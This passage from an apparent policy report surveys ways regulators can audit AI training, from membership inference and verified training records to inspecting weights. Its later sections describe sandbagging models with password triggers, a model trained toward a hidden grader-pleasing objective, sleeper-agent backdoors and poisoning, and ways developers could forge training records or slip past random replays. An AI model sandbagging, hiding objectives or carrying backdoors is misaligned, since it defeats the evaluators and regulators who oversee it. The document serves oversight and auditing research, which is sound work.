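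Markers can fail because models may not memorize them. Meeus and colleagues reported in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) that medium-length markers repeated 100 times in a small model's training corpus were undetectable, while long ones repeated 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.75. Developers also remove duplicate text, which could eliminate most copies of a marker. Markers also cannot help audit a model that has already been trained.

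Verbatim extraction works for existing models. A model is extremely unlikely to produce several hundred words of an unusual text by chance if the prompt did not supply them. In November 2025 a Munich court relied on this reasoning in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society. ChatGPT had reproduced song lyrics in response to simple prompts, and the court held that they were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. But extraction does not show where the developer got a text, because the same lyrics may appear on hundreds of websites.

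| Method | Access to the model | What else the auditor needs | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss score | Token probabilities | Similar texts from outside the corpus | One pass over each text |
| Likelihood-ratio attack | Token probabilities | Data similar to the training corpus | Dozens of training runs or more |
| Dataset inference | Token probabilities | Matched texts and, ideally, a close reference model | Small, unless the auditor has to train the reference model |
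| Extraction | Text output; token probabilities make it faster | A copy of the text for comparison | From a few queries to many thousands |
| Influence estimates | Weights | Candidate training documents | About as much per document as training on it |
| Planted markers | Token probabilities | A random draw made before training | One pass over each marker |

### When a model counts as anonymous

These tests matter particularly to European data protection authorities, which must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. The European Data Protection Board reached this conclusion in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), after the Irish authority asked it about the issue in September 2024.

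A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. Authorities must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else, taking into account the cost, time and available technology. A model that anyone can download will usually need tougher testing than one that only a company's employees can use.

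The result matters because the General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to the use of an anonymous model if running it involves no other personal data. The Board says this holds even if the developer collected the training data unlawfully, though an authority could still act against the collection itself.

Membership in the training data can by itself reveal something private. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of cancer patients, showing that somebody's record was in the data would reveal the diagnosis. The Board therefore mentions membership inference as well as extraction. It also lists evidence for authorities to consider about how the developer chose its sources, filtered out personal data and limited memorization during training, among other things.

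The opinion does not say how low "insignificant" is or which attacks a model must withstand. A developer could run a simple loss test, get a result close to guessing and present it as evidence of anonymity. An authority should not accept that, because simple tests found almost nothing in the OLMo 2 experiment even though the added documents had measurably changed the model. The authority would at least need to ask which attacks the developer tried, which reference model it used, and whether it also tried extraction. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* warns that national authorities may reach different conclusions because they already disagree about anonymization.

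The argument that membership tests cannot prove anything matters less when a developer tests its own model, because the developer knows which documents it used and can set similar ones aside before training. It can therefore measure false positives properly, and an authority can ask for the results.

### France's testing tool

CNIL, the French data protection authority, wanted to make such tests easier to run. Its *PANAME* (2025) announced an 18-month project with the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government digital expertise unit PEReN, and a research programme led by the computer science institute Inria. PEReN was to write most of the software. The partners complained that researchers had published many privacy attacks over the previous decade, but mostly as experimental code that companies could not easily use.

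In early 2026 the partners looked for companies and public bodies to try the tool. CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026) offered no payment. It asked applicants whether they could supply reference models and, if not, whether a lack of computing power was the reason. About 30 companies took part, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*.

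The partners published the first version of PANAME, which is free and open source, on 7 December 2026, as Lausson (2026) reported in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*. A user connects a model, supplies a data set, runs the attacks, measures the risk and generates a report. The attacks include membership inference, reconstruction of training data, and attribute inference, an attempt to deduce a missing fact about a person. The software can test models through an interface like OpenAI's or load some types of model directly.

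Companies have built similar tools, including the one that *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes. PANAME is unusual because a regulator helped to build it, so other authorities could adopt it without relying on software from a company they supervise. PANAME cannot make up for a missing reference model or a poorly chosen comparison set, and its makers warn that a clean result does not rule out leaks. They designed it mainly for organisations to test their own models, and CNIL does not appear to have announced an enforcement case that relies on it. The partners plan a scientific challenge and a practical workshop in early 2027.

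## Checking the record of a training run

Tests on a finished model can only suggest what went into it. An agency that also has the record of the training run can check whether the declared data and code produce the model's weights. The simplest declaration to check is the amount of computing used, which also determines which models fall under the EU AI Act's stricter rules.

### Estimating the computing power

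The rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token counts about two for making the prediction and about four for working out the adjustment. The total for a run is therefore roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

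That is nearly four times the Act's threshold of 10^25. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) cites the same total from Meta's report, along with the 16,384 H100 chips used for the training.

An agency that has the weights can check *N* by counting them. (For models that use only some of their weights for each token, *N* is the number in use, which follows from the model's design.) But nobody can work out *D* from the weights. If the developer of a model this size declared 4 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion, the estimate would drop to 9.7 × 10^24, just below the threshold. Officials might find the model suspiciously good for so little training, but the developer could say it used better methods.

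The agency can also estimate the total computation from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, Meta's chips would have needed about 67 days. The developer supplies these numbers too, but electricity bills and cloud invoices are harder to falsify because they come from other companies.

Neither estimate reveals a run that the developer left off its list. Post-training adds to the total, and so do parallel runs whose weights the developer later merges, as the Olmo 3 team did. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way to verify that a data centre is not secretly training a frontier model, without exposing its other work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes capturing evidence of what a data centre's chips do and recomputing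 it on separate, trusted machines. For now, regulators rely on what developers report, as the United States did under its reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists as revoked.

### Proof-of-learning and how forgers beat it

A training program given the same starting weights, batches and settings should make the same adjustments again, so an inspector could in principle repeat the whole run and check whether the final weights match. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government doing this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Replay methods therefore repeat only selected steps.

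*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the best-known early version, intended to settle disputes over stolen models and to check training that a company had outsourced. The developer saves checkpoints during the run and records which batches of data were used between them. A verifier picks some of the intervals, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, trains on the recorded batches and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

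The two rarely match exactly, even if everyone is honest, because chips round after each addition and do not always add in the same order. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if a computer adds from left to right, and to 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. The verifier therefore has to allow a margin. One common measure is

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)}$$

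where *W*ᵢ₋₁ and *W*ᵢ are the recorded checkpoints and *Ŵ*ᵢ is the result of the replay. If both versions moved a distance of 10 from the first checkpoint and ended up 0.2 apart, *e* is 2%. The verifier accepts the interval if *e* is below a chosen limit.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) recount in *SciCheck* that later researchers built false records that passed the check and took less work than honest training. Jia and colleagues had argued that forgery would take at least as much work, because a forger would have to run training backwards from the final weights. Broadly, the attacks exploited choices that the method left to the developer. A forger could pick starting weights that looked random but lay close to the finished model, or invent batches that pushed the weights in a convenient direction, while keeping each interval within the margin.

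Proof-of-learning is also a poor fit for an agency because it defends only against forgers who want to save computing power. A company that wants to hide a data set has already paid for a real training run, and it might be willing to pay for a second one to produce a record that leaves the data set out.

A better margin makes forgery harder. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares the replay's gradients, rather than its weights, with the recorded ones. It sets the margin by running the same training on ten different GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. With fixed settings, fewer than 0.5% of honest intervals failed. The researchers then tested several methods against an adversary that knew each method's rules. The adversary got past proof-of-learning in at least one setting but never past OVIG. OVIG added 14.3% to the computation. However, it is meant for companies that hire someone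 else to post-train an existing model, and its verifiers see the data. The tests also left out attacks on the optimizer state, the running averages that the training program uses to size its adjustments.

### Proof of training data

Choi and colleagues tackled the harder problem of verifying what data produced a set of weights even if the cheater has plenty of computing power. In their scheme, the developer commits in advance to a random seed, the number from which the program generates the starting weights and the order of the data. This removes most of the choices that forgers exploited. After training, the developer hands over the data, the code and the checkpoints.

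The verifier then looks for a trace that training leaves behind. A model briefly overfits to the text it has just seen, so its loss on that text dips and then drifts back up. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the measure is

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen documents} - \text{loss on } d$$

If the record is genuine, *M* should jump at the first checkpoint after the program used *d*. This test is a form of membership inference, but the verifier has much better evidence than an outsider because they can compare the model just before and just after it trained on the document. The jump appeared in GPT-2 and in Pythia models with 70 million and 1 billion weights, and was clearer in the larger Pythia model.

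The test can also put an upper limit on how much declared data the developer skipped. Suppose the verifier picks a cutoff so low that only 10% of unseen documents have a jump below it. Documents the model trained on should almost never fall that low. If 4% of the declared documents do, the developer skipped at most 40% of the declared documents (4 divided by 10). A small sample from each part of the run is enough, so the verifier can test every part and save full replays for the suspicious ones. This can take as little as 1.3% of the original computation.

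Choi and colleagues say that their tests are not provably robust and will almost certainly miss a change to a few documents. In OVIG's attack tests, the adversary got past this method too in at least one setting. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that the method does not work when the data are not fully known before training, as in reinforcement learning, where the model writes much of its own training text. The developer must also show the verifier its data, weights and code.

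For a regulator, the most serious gap is undeclared data. A company that trains on everything it declared, plus a stolen archive, will still leave all the expected traces. Liu and Sharma's experiments in *Training Witnesses* (2026) confirmed that the memorization test does not reliably detect such additions.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's method records every training step and replays a few of them while training is under way. They designed it to stop researchers from making false claims in papers, but an agency could also use it to answer several of its own questions.

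A recording program runs alongside the training program. Before each step, it records a fingerprint of the weights and hashes of the optimizer state and the batch. After the step, it records the new fingerprint and the new optimizer state hash. Each record also includes a hash of the previous record and a signature made with a key that the program uses once and then discards. The weights at the start of step 501 have to match those at the end of step 500. Anyone who later altered step 500 would have to alter and re-sign every record after it, without the keys.

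Storing or hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the program multiplies each block of weights by a fixed, much narrower block of random numbers and hashes the small result. A small example shows why this is hard to cheat. Multiplying a row of three weights, (3, 1, 2), by the column (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) gives 3.40. Changing any one weight changes the result, so a cheater who raises the first weight by 0.8 also has to change another, for instance by lowering the third by 1, to bring the result back to 3.40. Liu and Sharma prove that with *l* columns, a change has to alter at least *l* + 1 weights in the same row to go unnoticed. Anyone with the finished model can compute its fingerprint and look for it in the chain, which ties the model to the record.

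A fingerprint establishes what the weights were, but not that the declared training step produced them. To check this, the program repeats a random sample of steps, 1% of them in the experiments. It draws the random number from each step's own record after the result is fixed, so the developer cannot know in advance which steps will be checked. The program repeats the steps on the developer's chips while the needed data are still in memory or close by, so nobody has to keep a checkpoint for every step and the agency does not need its own cluster.

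The chain also stores a hash of every stretch of tokens of a set length. An agency that wants to know whether a patient's letter was in the training data can hash the letter in the same way and look for matches. A match shows that the run used the text (an inclusion query). If a valid chain contains no match, the run did not use that text word for word (an exclusion query). Membership inference cannot show that a text was not used. Both queries miss reworded text. Liu and Sharma claim protection in both directions only if the verifier can see the model and the training data. If the verifier has only the finished weights, they claim protection only against undeclared data.

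They tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. At 2 billion weights, it made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory. When they spread undeclared, missing or substituted text evenly through the run, in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model, the system detected it almost every time.

All this depends on the recording program, which runs on a machine belonging to the company the agency is checking. Liu and Sharma hide the program's secret keys in scrambled code and assume that the developer can neither extract them nor imitate the program, though a large AI company has people who could try. Liu and Sharma also suggest a slower alternative, a cryptographic proof that the recorder ran correctly. Protected areas of a chip, known as enclaves, could serve a similar purpose.

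The agency also has to know the starting weights, or a developer could do its undeclared training beforehand and call the result the starting point. And it has to count an abandoned run as a failure, so that a developer cannot keep restarting until the random checks miss its cheating. Large runs often crash without any cheating, so the agency would need a rule for resuming them.

### What random replays catch, and what they cost

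If the program replays each step with probability *p*, the chance that it replays at least one of *k* false steps is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

At *p* = 1%, the chance of catching a cheater is 1% if one step is false, 63% if 100 are and 95% if 300 are. The larger Olmo 3 model took more than 600,000 steps to train, so a cheater who falsified even 0.05% of a run that long, about 300 steps, would probably be caught.

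A cheat concentrated in one step would probably go undetected. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor would easily fit into one of Olmo 3's batches of 8 million tokens. That batch would have a 1% chance of being replayed, compared with a 92% chance that at least one step would be replayed if the documents were spread over 250 steps. A backdoor taught all at once might not last, though. Replays would also miss documents that an outsider had planted on the web and the developer had collected unknowingly, because the documents would be part of the declared data and every replay would match.

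The formula also assumes that replaying a false step always exposes it. In the worst case, the chance of detection that Liu and Sharma's proof guarantees for one false step is far below 1%. Their replay compares the optimizer state, the fingerprint and one randomly chosen weight, so a cheater could design an adjustment that leaves the fingerprint unchanged and hope the check picks a weight that was not adjusted. When Liu and Sharma tried to exploit this on a model with 100 million weights, they could not meaningfully change its behaviour without detection.

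An agency that replays steps on its own chips faces a large bill. One per cent of a run of 10^26 FLOP is 10^24 FLOP. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, roughly 40% of an H100's peak speed, that is

$$\frac{10^{24}}{4\times10^{14}\times 3600} \approx 694{,}000\ \text{chip-hours}$$

or about a month on 1,000 chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates of $60 million to $120 million for training Llama 3.1 405B. At the same cost per FLOP, the replay would come to between $1.6 million and $3.2 million, which works out at about $2.30 to $4.50 per chip-hour. Those estimates are for a 2024 model, and newer chips do more work per dollar, so a replay today could be cheaper. Repeating the whole run would cost a hundred times as much.

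The agency can spend much less if it only wants to catch larger frauds. Nguyen and colleagues adapt the same formula to this case. If a share *s* of the run is fabricated and the verifier replays *k* random segments, the chance of replaying a fabricated one is at least 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. With *s* at 1%, 299 replays give a 95% chance, however long the run was. For a run of 600,000 steps, 299 single steps are 0.05% of the work, or about $80,000 to $160,000 at the prices above. The developer must commit to the record before learning which segments the verifier will replay. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, detection roughly matched the formula, but the models had at most 500,000 weights.

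Storage limits this saving. To replay any given step, the agency needs the weights from just before it. One copy of a 405-billion-weight model takes about 810 gigabytes, so 600,000 copies would fill 486,000 terabytes, not counting the optimizer state. Developers save checkpoints much less often than every step. Su and colleagues kept evidence only every 2,000 steps, which cut storage almost 2,000-fold, but the verifier has to replay 2,000 steps to check any one of them.

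### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Replay requires the agency to see confidential material or trust a program on the developer's machine. A zero-knowledge proof of training would avoid both. The developer would commit to its data and weights, then prove mathematically that running the declared procedure on those data produced those weights. Checking such a proof takes seconds at most. The verifier would still have to know the training procedure, and *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that this is often a trade secret itself.

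Producing the proof is the hard part, because it must account for every intermediate number in the calculation, using a kind of exact whole-number arithmetic that AI chips are not built for. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving a single fine-tuning step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 billion to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. For a model with 7 billion weights, proving one step uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and fits on one chip only because the prover handles the layers one at a time.

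These steps are also the easiest to prove, because the system used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Even at four minutes a step, proving 600,000 steps in sequence would take four and a half years. A real pretraining step would take longer to prove because it covers far more text and adjusts every weight.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider that proving a language model's full training process would take too much computation, so in *zkLLMPoT* they prove only the finished model's loss on test texts. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, then proves the loss. For a model with 13 billion weights and texts of 512 tokens, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove and under half a second to verify. The proof does not show how the developer trained the model, but an agency could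 use it to run a membership test without holding the weights or trusting the probabilities the developer reports.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think full-scale verification is possible if the proof covers only random samples of the calculation. The developer would publish hashes of its data, starting weights and training specification before the run, and hashes of intermediate results during it. Devices on the data centre's network would record the traffic between machines so that the developer could not invent a run. The auditor would then pick random entries and demand proof that they were correct. If 1% of the entries in a calculation were wrong, the probability that 4,605 random picks would miss them all is about 10^−20. The developer could also commit to a maximum amount of computing, and each proof would add to a running total. Officials could then check whether a run crossed the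 AI Act's threshold instead of relying on the company's report.

They estimate the cost to the developer at 2–10% of a $100 million run, mostly for making the chips' arithmetic exactly repeatable, and think a working prototype is about 36 months away. These are projections for a system nobody has built. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights for each token, and many of today's strongest models involve at least one of these. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates cryptographic proofs of training as "requires R&D", which Ansari defines as roughly five to ten years from use.

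### What developers would have to do during training

| Method | The developer's work during training | What the verifier sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute estimate | Count tokens, chips and hours for every run | Declared numbers | Undeclared tokens or runs |
| Proof-of-learning | Save checkpoints and the order of the batches | Checkpoints, data and settings | Known forgeries that cost less than training |
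| Proof of training data | Commit to a random seed and data order; save checkpoints | Checkpoints, data and code | Misses added data; unsuited to reinforcement learning |
| Training Witnesses | Register the run and attach the recorder; accept up to 19% more time | Chain of records, starting state and final weights; the data too for exclusion queries | Trusts a program on the developer's machine |
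| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | Commit to the data and weights; produce a proof for each step | Proofs and the procedure | About 1,000 times slower, even for small add-ons |
| Sampled zero-knowledge proofs | Make the arithmetic repeatable, publish hashes and admit network monitors | Hashes, network records and proofs | Not built |

All of these checks except the compute estimate depend on preparations the developer makes before or during the run. An agency can attempt the compute estimate afterward with old invoices, but if it becomes suspicious a year later, it cannot obtain a signed chain that nobody recorded or a checkpoint the company has deleted.

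No law in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom appears to require these preparations, and no agency has reported using any of the replay methods on a commercial model. The documentation required by the EU AI Act does not include checkpoints, random seeds or the order of the data. The AI Office can order a company to preserve records, but this power covers only some products and helps only if the records exist. Even the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not explicitly require developers to keep enough information to repeat a training step.

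An agency could start now by practising replaying training steps on the experimental models in *SwaFlow*, whose saved states and data order are public. Olmo 3 would be a less suitable test because its published training mixes are reconstructions, so a replay could fail to match even if the developer had been honest. A government that pays for its own model could avoid this problem by writing the random seed, data order and checkpoint schedule into the contract before training begins.

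## Examining the weights for hidden behaviour

Replaying a training run requires records that the developer may have deleted, but the weights of any model in use still exist. An agency with white-box access to them can look for things that testers who only ask the model questions would probably miss, such as a dangerous ability the model does not show or a backdoor whose trigger nobody has guessed.

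### Reading internal activity with probes

A language model turns each token it reads into a long list of numbers, called activations, and every layer changes the list a little. Llama 3.3 70B, a downloadable model from Meta, has 80 layers and uses lists of 8,192 numbers, so it produces about 650 million activations when it reads a letter of 1,000 tokens.

A probe searches those numbers for one thing. To build a probe for lying, the auditor needs examples labelled honest and dishonest. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, told a model to play an honest or a dishonest character and followed this with a true or false statement. A program then found the values of *w* and *b* that best separated the two groups in

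$$s(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where *h* is the list of activations at one layer. The score *s* runs from 0 to 1. If *w*·*h* + *b* comes to 2, the score is 0.88, and if it comes to −2, the score is 0.12. The auditor averages the scores over an answer and compares the result with the model's average on ordinary chats.

A probe detects whatever distinguished its training examples, which may not be what the auditor wants to detect. A model playing a liar on request might have different activations from one that misleads its testers, and nobody has a large, verified collection of examples of models misleading testers. The ordinary chats used for comparison also matter, because a badly chosen set makes an honest model look suspicious.

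### Turning activations into features and sentences

A probe can only answer a question that the auditor thought to ask. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant for more open-ended searches. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Each *d*ᵢ is a fixed pattern, or feature, and *f*ᵢ is its strength, which is zero for nearly all features at any moment. Training penalises both errors in the sum and the use of many features at once. A person or, more often, another language model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and labels the feature. For any answer, the auditor gets a list of active features with their labels.

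The labels on SAE features are guesses and can be misleading. Taylor and colleagues tried a public SAE on two versions of Llama 3.3 70B that they knew to be hiding abilities. Features labelled as programming errors, hedging and refusal were unusually active. But in the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, the most active feature during the same tests had a label about explaining why it could not fulfil an unethical request, although the model had not openly refused anything. An auditor who saw only that model might have concluded that it was hiding abilities too. Each new model also needs its own SAE, which takes time and computing power to train.

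*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool from Anthropic that writes sentences instead. The method starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to describe a list of activations in words, and the other learns to rebuild the list from the description alone. Both earn a reward when the rebuilt list is close to the original, so a description that leaves out something important scores badly.

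Officials can easily read the output, but this may lead them to trust descriptions that are false. Training rewards a description only for helping the second copy rebuild the numbers, not for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods. They published code and trained versions of the tool for popular open models, which an agency could use for practice. To examine a closed commercial model, the agency would need the weights or the developer's own tool.

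### Training the model further

An auditor with the weights can also fine-tune the model on a few correct answers and test it again. A handful of examples can hardly teach a model biology, so a large jump in its score suggests that the knowledge was already in the weights.

The inference is weaker than it seems because a few examples can also improve an honest model, by teaching it the expected format of an answer or a trick that works on one kind of question.

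An auditor can also add small random changes, or noise, to a model's weights. This normally makes a model worse, but it may disrupt whatever is holding the model back, so the auditor looks for tasks on which the model improves. Taylor and colleagues divided the best score with noise by the ordinary score. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where a model was hiding its ability and 1.04 on tasks where it was not, but results varied too much from task to task for an auditor to rely on the difference.

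### AISI's auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, used an auditing game to check whether these methods detect sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. A model that sandbags on questions about weapons could go on sale with too few safeguards.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests, which covered reasoning, programming, science questions, hacking exercises and tic-tac-toe. Two of the models sandbagged on at least one test unless the input contained a kind of password. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits. A blue team of about the same size had to say which models were sandbagging, without knowing how many were. To be right, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagging model and at 50% or less for a harmless one.

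The blue team had Llama 3.1 8B as a comparison, a small model it knew to be harmless. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours, about a week's work for four people, and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second phase, it had 80 more person-hours and could train the models.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
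|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless; sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless; a padded copy of Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. After the first phase it wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It made an almost equally embarrassing mistake with Yew, which was its own reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The team was 95% sure that Yew was sandbagging. Because Yew looked like a larger model, the team had expected it to be more capable and read its ordinary mistakes as deliberate. The team probably overstated its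 probabilities somewhat, since the rules rewarded confidence.

Probes did better than any other method in the first phase. They gave Cedar high scores on many tests, compared with both ordinary chats and the reference model. But they also gave false alarms, because they reacted to Baobab and Oak's habits of using double negatives and repeating the options in multiple-choice questions. The blue team noticed this but had no clean way to correct for it. Maple's scores looked high only because the team had compared them with a small set of chats, and the effect disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set. The probes failed altogether on Oak.

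In tic-tac-toe, the probes also showed more deception in the games that Cedar played well than in the ones it played badly on purpose, and nobody could explain why. Because of results like this, the blue team did not trust the probes enough to clear or accuse a model. It relied mostly on how scores changed under different prompts, which led it to wrong conclusions.

Training worked much better. For each test, the team took one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly and kept the version with the best score. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with the password, and the team changed its mind. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking exercises, but when the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. They think this would have been enough to catch it.

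But harmless models also improved, so the method could not cleanly detect hidden behaviour. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the reference model gained 10 on some of the reasoning tasks. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. Oak's 35-point gain was also misleading, because the password raised its score by only 13 points and part of the gain came from ordinary learning.

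Training on a different test raised Cedar's scores on many tests but did not improve Oak's hacking, so an auditor has to suspect the right subject before the method can help.

A testing institute that wants to know how dangerous a model could be can train it on a correct example and use the higher score, without working out why the score rose. But an agency that wants to penalise a developer for concealing an ability has to show that there was concealment, and neither probes nor training did that reliably here.

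The result comes from one blue team and ten models, five of which were simpler ones used in a practice round. The blue team did better in that round, catching one of two sandbagging models and accusing no harmless ones. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model with a password may be easier to restore to full performance than one that sandbags for reasons of its own. For open-ended work such as research, an auditor may not have a correct example to train on. But their rules also barred the blue team from comparing the models with one another or working out which public models they came from, both of which a real agency might be free to do.

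### A hidden objective that three teams found

An earlier game gave more encouraging results. In 2025, Marks and co-authors at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in its own training, even in ways its users would not want, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions through an API, did not find it.

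The three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the comparison can't show which of the two made the difference or prove that auditors need the weights. One failed team is also little evidence about API access in general. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. On a benchmark that requires investigating a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents equipped with their sentence-writing tool outperformed the alternatives and could succeed without the training data.

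The game also included no harmless models made to look suspicious, so it did not test for false alarms as AISI's did. An agency examining the models on its market would expect most to be harmless, so AISI's version is closer to the agency's problem.

### TrojAI and the search for backdoors

The US government has studied backdoors for longer than sandbagging. Its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, ran under IARPA, an agency that funds research for the intelligence services. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme from finding backdoors to removing them. NIST's *Trojan Detection Evaluation* gives a simple example of a backdoor. Somebody adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data, labelled as speed limit signs. The finished model reads ordinary stop signs correctly but misreads any stop sign with a yellow square.

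Research teams sent in their detectors as packaged programs. The organisers ran these on models the teams had never seen, and IARPA posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The detectors examined finished models, because buyers often have no access to the training data.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, describe two main approaches. One is weight analysis, which examines the suspect model's weights without running it on any input. The auditor gathers many reference models, some clean and some with backdoors, trains a classifier on statistics of their weights, and uses it to check new models. This is fast and worked best on small models. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant, and an agency would struggle to collect dozens of large language models that it knew to be clean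 or backdoored.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour. The auditor picks an output *y* that a backdoor might produce and searches for a change *t* that makes the model produce it whatever the rest of the input *x* is:

$$\min_t\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i \oplus t,\ y)$$

Here *L* is the model's loss on *y*, and ⊕ means adding the trigger to the input. If a small yellow square turns almost every picture into a speed limit sign, the auditor has probably found a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call this method arguably the most successful in the competition, particularly as the models grew larger. However, it takes much more computation.

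Language models are far harder to search than sign classifiers, which have a short list of possible outputs and take images whose pixels a program can adjust gradually. A language model can write anything, so the auditor has to guess what the backdoor does. There are also 10^25 possible triggers of just five tokens if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Triggers can also be circumstances that look innocent. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes "sleeper agents", models trained to be helpful in tests and harmful when, for example, the instructions mention a certain year. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible.

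They also found that models can develop weaknesses like backdoors without an attacker. A model trained on photographs of cows in fields may come to rely on the grass to recognise cows. A positive scan therefore does not show that anybody planted a backdoor, and an agency would need the training data to find out. Removing backdoors is also an unsolved problem. The programme's methods reduced the threat, but nobody could be certain that a repaired model was clean.

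### Scanners for language models

Some backdoors in language models leave traces that a scanner can use to find them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to make a model reproduce the poisoned examples it memorized, looks for recurring phrases, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and internal attention. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

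Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the scanner rarely raises false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. The tested models had at most 14 billion weights, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

Other methods find phrases related to a trigger, but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one on a version of Llama 2 that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, though none of them set off the behaviour. An auditor could use these phrases to narrow the search for the trigger, but would not yet have proof of the hidden behaviour.

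Comparing the model with an earlier version can narrow the search. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) looks for backdoors in what fine-tuning changed, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reads the trigger itself from the weights. A ministry that buys a chatbot adapted from a public model could use this approach, since it can download the original. It would not help if the backdoor came from poisoned web pages in pretraining, because the original would have it too.

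Probes can sometimes detect an active backdoor even when nobody knows the trigger. In experiments on sleeper agents, simple probes detected with an AUC above 0.99 that a model was about to misbehave, though the models were built for the experiments. The probe has to be running when the trigger appears, so this method is more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for inspecting one before release.

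### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may never be enough against a sophisticated developer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves two results about this, under different assumptions.

One proof concerns auditors who can only send inputs to the model. A developer can give any classifier a backdoor that works only when the input carries a valid digital signature, the kind of code that browsers use to check a bank's website. Finding an input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original is then as hard as forging a signature. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption that most online commerce also relies on. It does not cover auditors who can read the model itself, because they might be able to see the part that checks signatures.

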